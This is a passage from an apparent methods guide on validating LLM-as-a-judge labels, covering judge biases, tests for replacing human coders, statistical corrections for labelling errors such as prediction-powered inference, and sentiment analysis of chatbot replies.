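The team compares the judge's labels with the human coders' labels on outputs that were not used to improve the prompt. The main figure reported should be kappa or alpha, with a table of errors to show whether the judge misses cases or flags false ones. The team should also compare the judge's agreement with the coders to the coders' agreement with each other. A kappa of 0.45 between judge and coder, for example, is close to human agreement if two coders reach only 0.46.

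Raw agreement can considerably overstate how well a judge matches human verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts. Judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can't fully explain it. If "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from judges failing to recognise ties.

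### Position, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. To test for this, researchers show the judge the same pair in both orders and count how often it picks the same position both times. A judge that chose at random would do so half the time, so a rate well above 50% means that position determines many of the verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran the test with four judges on summaries of science news. Under forced choice, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. For long outputs, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another.

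The bias depends on the task as well as the judge. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose each slot within about 4 percentage points of half the time. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku picked the second slot in both orders in 794 of them, and the first slot in both orders in one. Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt matters too. Their judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning often reversed the bias.

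Repeating the same prompt will not reveal a judge's preference for one position. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 even though it chose one slot about 69% of the time. Swapping the order of the options reveals the preference, and better prompts can reduce it. When Zarei and colleagues allowed the answer "Equal" and had the judges assess each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. Pairs that a judge called equal both times counted as consistent, so part of the improvement may come from judges declining to choose.

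*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these inconsistencies come largely from close pairs, which often matter least for ranking models. The inconsistencies are a greater concern when each reply needs the right label. Judges that label one reply at a time cannot favour a reply for its position in a pair, but the order of the answer options can still affect them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this by rotating the options on a rating scale so that each score appears equally often in each position.

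The evidence that judges favor longer outputs is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but this fell to 57% after they held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. Some of the original preference may not be bias, since a longer summary can contain more useful information. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they tested only one prompt template and warn against assuming that the problem has gone away. A team that labels replies of very different lengths should check for the effect in its own data.

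Judges may also favour text that they or related models wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias on tasks where software could check the answer, such as following an instruction to use no commas. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio is probably so large because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code; its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On the instruction-following benchmark, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. Self-preference also shifted scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants.

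A strong model may be right to choose its own answers, since they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference fits this explanation, and that the harmful cases came mainly from questions the judge itself had answered wrongly. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at marking anybody's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated this difficulty from bias by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, its own authorship wasn't the reason. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after this comparison. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time on one benchmark, and subtracting the rate at which it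 voted for the substitutes left about half of that.

Self-preference matters most when researchers compare models, because a GPT judge might rate GPT replies as less hostile than they are. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using a judge from a model family that is not being compared, but notes that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

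### Deciding whether a model may replace a coder

None of these statistics says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that a model may replace human coders if it represents the group about as well as its individual members do. Their test needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one coder, $j$. For each item, compare how well the model and coder $j$ each match the remaining coders.
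2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as coder $j$, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which coder $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts.
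4. Repeat this for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some prompt, but success varied within datasets. For example, on images of skin lesions, the models passed for colour but did poorly on shape.

The basic test can pass a program that never applies a rare label. If the earlier example had a third coder, and all three said yes to the same 8 outputs and each said yes to 8 more alone, every pair of coders would produce the table above. A program that always answered "no" would lose to a given coder on the 8 outputs that all three marked, win on the 8 that only this coder marked, and tie on the other 184. Both shares would be 0.96, and the program would pass against all three coders even with the strictest of the three margins. Calderon and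 colleagues offer a modification for imbalanced labels, which anyone studying rare behaviour needs.

*AltRA-Test*, which shares several authors with the original, repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement, $1 - \alpha$, by less than 10%. In the three-coder example, alpha is 0.46, so the permitted drop is about 0.05. The program that always answers "no" would reduce alpha to about 0.21 and fail. This version also works when different people label different items, as is common in crowdsourcing.

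Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. On an image dataset with known correct answers, nine setups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups passed.

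A model that passes can stand in for a typical member of this group of coders. If the coders agree on almost nothing, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass while misrepresenting a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when tested against all the coders together, but three of them failed when tested against Latinx coders alone. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version that also fails a model for making the labels *more* uniform. Neither version can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders.

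### What published studies check

Desai and colleagues examined how social scientists validate such labels. They screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025 and found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those 27 papers included 50 measurement tasks.

| Finding | Tasks (of 50) | Papers (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the concept in a word or short phrase, without defining it | 29 | 13 |
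| Gave the model a detailed definition with rules for inclusion and exclusion | 4 | 3 |
| Reported how they extracted the label from the model's answer | 6 | 4 |
| Reported no validation | 8 | 6 |

One prompt, for example, asked "Is the following post offensive?" without defining "offensive". Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 checked only one kind of validity, usually convergent validity, which was most often measured as agreement with human labels. Desai and colleagues say in one place that 39 tasks checked convergent validity and in another that 38 did, so between 24 and 28 tasks relied on it alone.

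Many of these comparisons were also weak. For six tasks, researchers used human labels without reporting how well the coders agreed, and some compared only a tiny sample, such as 50 of 68,000 posts. Others compared the model with off-the-shelf software that they hadn't validated for the task. The 27 papers are early examples from prestigious journals, so practice elsewhere may be better or worse. Poorly validated labels may still be correct, but wrong labels can distort a study's conclusions.

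### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that even excellent agreement with human coders would show only that a model is a reliable coder. The model might reach the same labels by using surface features that tend to accompany the construct, such as words about injury when the construct is moral concern for suffering. Pita calls an instrument "theory-naive" if it assigns labels without using the relations that define the construct.

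Much of the evidence comes from studies that use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. In one study that Pita reviews, GPT-4 answered a separate yes/no question about each type and applied the authority label to only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as authority. In another, it was given all the types at once and used the authority label so often that people agreed with only 13% to 19% of its choices. Those studies may have differed in more than the prompt, but a third comparison used a single set of texts. In that comparison, a model used the authority label 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people once worked examples were added to the prompt. Labels for care stayed fairly stable across all three studies.

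These reversals show that a new prompt needs new validation, but they are weaker evidence for Pita's main claim, because an ordinary agreement check would have caught the problem. On authority, the best model in one study had an F1 of 0.25, while the best human coder reached 0.67. A study of speed dating fits the claim better. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both seem to have treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Pita acknowledges that this was a single study and that it tested prediction rather than coding by a definition.

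Desai and colleagues count agreement with human labels as evidence of convergent validity, giving it more weight than Pita does. How much weight it deserves depends on the construct and the coders. If experts can apply a definition directly to the text and have checked their labels for shortcuts, a model's agreement with them is good evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the model and the coders could be relying on the same misleading cue. Agreement between two language models is weaker still, since an LLM judge's labels may match a model's self-report even when people's judgments of its replies do not.

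Pita's remedy, "grain calibration", breaks the construct into yes/no questions taken from its theory. For care, the model might have to decide whether the text refers to suffering, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a moral stance towards it. The model must quote the passage that supports each answer. An explicit rule then combines the answers, for example a logistic regression:

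$$P(\text{care}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3)}}.$$

Each $x$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the weights $b$ show how much each answer counts. A clinical report of an injury might get a yes to the first two questions and a no to the third, so the rule should not label it as care. If the weight on moral stance is near zero, the instrument leaves out something the theory requires, and the researcher rewrites the questions.

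This makes mistakes much easier to find than a single yes/no answer does, but it only partly resolves the objection. The weights come from fitting the rule to human labels, so if the coders relied on a misleading cue, the rule can reproduce their mistake. Pita replies that researchers should judge the weights by the theory and not by how well they predict the labels. That helps when the cue produces strange weights, but not when the model relies on a misleading cue to answer the individual questions. It could answer yes to "does the writer take a moral stance?" whenever the text sounds emotional, and then pick a quotation that fits. A relevant quotation shows that the text contains some support for the answer, but not that the model based its answer on that passage.

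The paper contains no original data, and Pita leaves the demonstration to a later paper. A convincing test would change one component of a text at a time. Researchers could take an injury report, add a sentence of condemnation, and see whether only the answer about moral stance changes. They could also add emotional words without condemnation, which should change none of the answers. Where the theory says that every component is necessary, they could require a yes to all three questions from the start instead of fitting the rule to human labels.

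## How labelling errors change the conclusions drawn

Even an LLM judge that agrees well with human coders makes mistakes, and how those mistakes affect a study depends on which replies it mislabels. Suppose a team wants to know which of two models flatters users more. Under the team's codebook, both models actually flatter users in 10% of their replies. The judge catches 80% of the flattering replies from each model, but it also wrongly flags 5% of model A's non-flattering replies and 10% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more warmly.

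### A false difference between two models

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge flags, here 0.80. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 0.95 for model A and 0.90 for model B. If the true rate is $p$, the judge's labels give a measured rate of

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

The measured rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% for A and 17% for B. With 5,000 replies from each model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points. If the measured rates were really equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion tries. Labelling more replies would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias caused by labelling errors.

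A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

This gives 0.075 / 0.75 = 10% for A and 0.07 / 0.70 = 10% for B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The false difference arises because the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If they were the same, the measured difference would equal the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 4 points would be measured as 3 points. Equal error rates can therefore hide a real difference, but on average they can't create one, and they can reverse one only if the judge is worse than chance.

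The correction also needs separate error rates for each model. If the team used the average false-alarm rate of 7.5% for both models, the corrected estimates would be 6.9% for A and 13.1% for B, and the false gap would grow from 4.5 to 6.2 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw labels, and 33 points lower (interval 19 to 49) under the formula with shared error rates. The judge's sensitivity and specificity, which add up to 1 when a judge is no better than chance, added up to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's.

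The two models were almost tied on maths questions, and the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly. The shared formula still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore a weak reason to assume the rates are equal.

The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with deployed transaction agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged none. With $q = 0$, the formula gives a zero or negative rate whatever the specificity.

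### Errors that follow the people interviewed

Comparisons between groups of people have the same problem. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. Ashwin and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two Llama 2 models detailed instructions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes. They then tested whether the models' errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, education and the sex of the child.

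For many codes, ChatGPT's labelling errors differed between groups of people. The sociologists' labels showed low educational ambition significantly more often among refugees than among hosts, while ChatGPT's labels showed a non-significant difference in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents were significantly more likely to have low ambitions for sons than for daughters, while the sociologists' labels showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. ChatGPT still matched the sociologists on 91% of labels, but high agreement is easy to reach when most codes are rare.

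Ashwin and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. According to Pita, the best of the four models tested made errors related to the interviewees' characteristics on 10 of the 19 codes. A small classifier trained on the sociologists' labels made such errors on only one code.

The study is poor evidence about how often a current model would make such errors. The 2023 models are now very old and were given machine translations into English, while the classifier had the advantage of learning from interviews with the same population. It is still worth checking, as the study did, whether the judge's errors on the human-labelled subset are related to any variable in the planned analysis.

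### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how labelling errors change conclusions across 37 tasks from 21 social-science datasets. The tasks included labelling stance, ideology, hate speech and humour. The study collected 13 million labels from 18 models, ranging from 1-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma models to GPT-4o, using five to seven prompts per task.

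Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half of the groupings were based on information in the datasets, such as the author's sex, and the rest on keywords. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

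The model's labels could produce a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), miss one that the human labels showed, or reverse its direction. Baumann and colleagues define the overall risk as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{missed effects} + \text{reversed effects}}{2}.$$

The false-positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which they do show one. Dividing by two gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

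| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Random labels miss almost all real effects but produce few false positives. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced more than three times as many false positives, as would be expected if its errors differed between the groups being compared.

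Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily a dishonest researcher could get a chosen result by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false positive. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. These figures are high partly because the study tried at least 90 combinations. With 90 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 99%. The combinations labelled the same texts, so they weren't independent and this calculation is only a rough guide. Using only the seven best models lowered the figure for false positives to 69.7% and the figure for hidden effects to 68.1%.

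Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to predict wrong conclusions, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Over half of the explained variation came from whether there was a significant difference to find, 21% from the task and 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold. The model's accuracy on the task contributed 8%, and the style of prompt about 0.1%. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Agreement between human coders did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, and labels from a model that passed Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing a coder could still lead to one.

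Some of these "wrong" conclusions are trivial. If the human labels give p = 0.049 and the model's give p = 0.051, this counts as a missed effect, although the results are practically the same. But Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Their 31% figure is an average over several prompts for a model far weaker than current ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion fell as models improved, though with diminishing returns, so the figure for today's best models is probably lower.

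Baumann and colleagues also claim that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels, although they capped each dataset at about 10,000 texts. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, against 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels, whether alone or mixed with human ones. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a significance test on correct labels should give about 5% false positives at any sample size, though a small sample misses more real effects.

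### Prediction-powered inference

A team can instead combine a few human labels with many model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple way to do this for an average:

1. Have coders label a random sample of $n$ replies.
2. Have the judge label the same $n$ replies and a much larger set of $N$ others.
3. Take the judge's average over the large set.
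4. Add the average gap between human and judge labels in the small sample.

With human labels $Y$ and judge labels $f$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j).$$

Suppose coders label 200 of model B's replies and find flattery in 20. The judge misses 4 of these and wrongly flags 18 others, so the coders' rate minus the judge's rate is (4 − 18) / 200, or −7 percentage points. The team adds this gap to the judge's 17% rate over the large set to get a corrected estimate of 10%, without having to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

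The method assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the unlabelled replies and that the human labels are correct. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. A team that tuned its judge's prompt on the 200 labelled replies would underestimate the judge's errors if it reused those replies for the estimate, so it needs to label new ones. When the assumptions hold, an inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

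In fact, a bad judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{large}} - \bar{f}_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human label, and the other two terms are the judge's averages over the large set and the small sample. With a weight of 0, the estimate is just the average human label, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The software picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

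Applying the standard large-sample formulas to the flattery example, with 200 human labels and 5,000 judge labels per model, gives these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin for the difference between A and B |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity formula, with separate rates | ±7.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

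The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of how common flattery is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes/no labels.

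Even PPI++ can't correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. PPI++ also needs human labels for every model in the comparison, so the labelling work grows with each new model.

### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists often want to relate a label to other variables, for example to see whether flattery depends on the user's age. Prediction-powered inference can handle regressions too, but Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a method for this purpose that lets researchers choose which texts coders should see more often:

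1. Give each text a known probability $\pi$ of going to an expert coder, and draw the sample accordingly.
2. Split all the texts into groups. For each group, use the expert labels from the *other* groups to train a model that predicts the expert label from the judge's label and other information. Call its prediction $g$.
3. Give each text a corrected label. This is $g$ if no expert has seen the text, and $g + (Y - g)/\pi$ if an expert has labelled it $Y$.
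4. Run the planned regression on the corrected labels.

Corrected labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. If experts label 200 of 5,000 replies at random, $\pi$ is 0.04. A reply with a prediction of 0.3 that an expert labels as flattery then gets a corrected label of 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.04 = 17.8. The correction is this large because each expert-labelled reply represents 25 replies, 24 of which no expert has read. Averaged over all the samples the team might have drawn, each reply's corrected label equals its expert label, however bad the predictions are.

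This guarantee requires every text to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. Researchers must therefore have the whole collection before they start, and can't let coders pick interesting cases. The chances can be unequal, which helps when a behaviour is rare. For example, researchers might send coders half of the replies the judge flagged and 2% of the rest. The text label must be the outcome in the regression, not one of the explanatory variables. The expert labels must also be correct, because a correction reproduces the experts' mistakes, as Halterman and Keith's simulation with an incomplete codebook showed.

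### How many human labels a judge can save

In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, a judge was 90% accurate, but 95% intervals based on its labels alone contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction, which combines the judge's labels with expert labels, fixes the coverage. It usually improves much less on the results from expert labels alone. With 100 expert labels on a misinformation dataset, the correction cut the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about as much as adding 35 expert labels would. On a toxicity dataset, where the judge was only 57% accurate, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9.

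If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, PPI++ can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1 - r^2)$, however many replies the judge labels. In the flattery example, $r$ is 0.68 for model A and 0.56 for model B, so 200 human labels can give at most the precision of about 370 for A and 290 for B. Doubling the effective number would require a correlation of about 0.71.

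In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a related limit for judges that grade answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were "even more modest". The limit matters most for testing the newest models, since a better judge may not exist. It matters less for constructs such as flattery, which a judge may recognise well even in the replies of a more capable model.

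Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a similar method that sends coders the texts the judge is likely to get wrong. Both greatly reduced false positives, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. The mixtures found more real effects partly because they declared so many differences significant, so human labels alone are a fairer comparison. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. Adding a strong model's labels helped when there were very few human labels.

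### What to fix in advance

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly register their choices before the analysis and report every configuration they try. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it doesn't remove bias. A registered judge with unequal false-alarm rates would still produce the false difference in flattery. The registered plan should therefore also state how many replies coders will label from each model, how the team will sample them and which correction it will use.

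The team should freeze the full text of the prompt, including any examples and the order of the answer options, before the judge labels any replies for the analysis. If it wants to check that the result holds across several prompts or judges, it should list them all beforehand and report all the results. It should also record the judge model's exact version and settings, since the provider can update or withdraw it. Keeping the judge's raw answers lets other researchers check the labels even then.

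The rule for extracting labels from answers should cover answers that fit no label or give two. The plan should also state any limit on answer length. Baumann and colleagues capped answers at 20 tokens, which could cut off the label if an explanation came before it.

The team needs a rule for replies the judge refuses to label, because refusals may be more common for one of the models. Suppose the judge refuses to label 1% of A's replies and 4% of B's. Depending on how many of the refused replies contain flattery, B's rate could vary by up to 4 points, almost as much as the false difference in the example. Having human coders label those replies removes this uncertainty. If there are too many to label by hand, the team can calculate the result twice, counting all of them as flattery and then none.

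## Sentiment and emotional tone

Researchers first used sentiment analysis to sort texts such as product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. They now apply it to language models' replies to learn whether one model sounds gloomier than another or writes more coldly to some users. "Sentiment" can mean several things, and one short reply can get a different label under each meaning. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant who asks for help with a dispute: "I'm so sorry. Your landlord's behaviour is outrageous, and you can win this."

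### Polarity, emotion, stance and regard

Polarity places a text on a single scale from negative to positive. Some researchers use two scales: valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how intense or activated it is. Fury and gloom both have low valence, but fury has much higher arousal. Others assign discrete emotions, such as anger, fear or joy, and may assign several to one text. Polarity loses much of this detail. As Pita points out, compassion and outrage both fall at its negative end.

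Stance is whether a text is for or against a particular target. It often matches polarity, but a writer can oppose a policy in cheerful words, and Pita cites evidence that a more accurate sentiment classifier is no better at detecting stance. Regard is how a text makes a demographic group look. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and gave examples where regard and sentiment differ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but makes XYZ look good.

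| Definition | Label for the landlord reply |
|---|---|
| Polarity, from counting words | Negative |
| Polarity, from a reader's overall impression | Positive or mixed |
| Valence and arousal | Mixed valence, fairly high arousal |
| Discrete emotions | Sympathy, anger, optimism |
| Stance | Against the landlord's behaviour, for the user's case |
| Regard | Not applicable, since the reply describes one landlord and no demographic group |

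### Counting words

The oldest instruments are word lists. LIWC, which psychologists have used for decades, sorts words into categories such as positive tone and negative tone, and reports each category as a percentage of all the words in a text. In the landlord reply, a simple list would count "win" as positive and "sorry" and "outrageous" as negative. That makes 7.7% of the 13 words positive and 15.4% negative. To get a single polarity score, researchers can divide the difference between the counts by their sum:

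$$\frac{P - N}{P + N} = \frac{1 - 2}{1 + 2} \approx -0.33.$$

The reply supports the user and most people would find it warm, but its score is negative because the chatbot mentions something bad to sympathise. The formula also ignores length, so a 500-word answer with one negative word and no positive ones would score −1.

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for social media posts, gives each word a weight based on people's ratings. It adjusts the weights for nearby words such as "not" and "very", adds them up to get a total $S$, and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1:

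$$\text{compound score} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + 15}}.$$

Weights can change the sign of the result. If "sorry" were worth −0.5, "outrageous" −2 and "win" +3, the total would be 0.5 and the reply would score about 0.13 (ignoring the effect of "so"). Longer texts also get more extreme scores. A passage whose weights total 4 gets a score of 0.72, but three copies of it in a row get 0.95, although the tone hasn't changed. Researchers who use VADER on chatbot answers therefore need to compare answers of similar length, or score each sentence separately.

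### Training a classifier

To train a classifier, researchers collect texts that people have labelled, take a language model that has already learned general patterns of language, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on texts they held back. For a new text, the classifier gives a probability for each label. A score of 0.97 for fear means that the classifier is nearly certain the label applies, not that the text is extremely fearful.

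Classifiers can use context that word lists miss, but they often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, trained classifiers on dozens of emotion datasets and tested each one on the others, using macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label). On a different dataset with the same kind of text, such as two sets of tweets, a typical classifier scored 65% as high as one trained on that dataset. Across different kinds of text, it scored 53% as high. Ratings of valence and arousal carried over much better, at 86%.

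### Prompting a judge, and how accurate the labels are

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, give a clear example of using an LLM judge. They asked the model which main emotion a message expressed, listed joy, sadness, anger and fear with a short description of each, and told it to answer with one name only. They counted an answer as an error if it named no emotion or more than one. They ran four wordings of the question and moved each emotion through all four positions in the list.

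GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, averaged 0.706 across ten datasets in five languages. A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.717, and one trained on a different dataset averaged 0.553. Results differed widely between datasets. GPT-6 Luna outscored the trained classifier 0.854 to 0.712 on German Reddit posts, but trailed it 0.563 to 0.778 on GoEmotions, a much larger English dataset. Its score typically varied by 1.3 points out of 100 between prompt wordings, compared with 7.3 for the small model Qwen3.5-2B.

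*Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested five recent low-cost models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tested four older models on Persian social media posts.

| Task | Source | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of polarity, English tweets | Zhang and Yu | 0.67–0.71 |
| Five levels of polarity, English film reviews | Zhang and Yu | 0.42–0.56 |
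| Four emotions, ten datasets | Piccolo and colleagues (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.71 |
| Eleven emotions, English tweets | Zhang and Yu | 0.44–0.53 |
| Polarity, Persian posts | *A Comparative Evaluation* | 0.80–0.81 |
| Discrete emotions, Persian posts | *A Comparative Evaluation* | 0.74–0.81 |

Models generally score lower when they have to make finer distinctions. Asking them to reason before answering did not help in Zhang and Yu's tests, where the average score across all tasks fell from 63.6% to 62.9%. Some errors probably come from inconsistent labels. Klinger found that prompted models did especially badly on "no emotion" and "surprise", and notes that datasets define those labels differently. Arousal is hard for a different reason, according to *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026). Models such as GPT-4 predicted it poorly from a prompt, but smaller models improved a great deal after training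 on examples. Disgust and surprise stayed difficult even after training.

These figures come mostly from tweets, posts and reviews, which differ from chatbot replies, so a team that studies chatbot replies needs to check its judge on them. Piccolo and colleagues also removed 5,237 texts that expressed more than one of their four emotions. The landlord reply expresses several, and its sympathy doesn't fit any of the four, so a high score on that test would be weak evidence that a judge can label the reply.

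### Whose emotion is it?

Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, asked eight AI systems 20 questions each about depression, anxiety and stress. They phrased each question for six kinds of user, such as "I am a man suffering from depression", collecting 2,880 answers. Classifiers trained on tweets and Reddit comments scored the answers for emotion. Fear averaged 0.974 in answers about anxiety and 0.324 in answers about depression.

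Varastehnezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems adapt their emotional tone to the user's problem. A simpler explanation is that answers about anxiety repeat the word "anxiety", which in tweets strongly suggests that the writer is afraid. A calm sentence about treatment options could score high for fear even if nobody in the conversation expressed any. Researchers could test this by replacing the condition's name with "this condition" in every answer and rescoring them.

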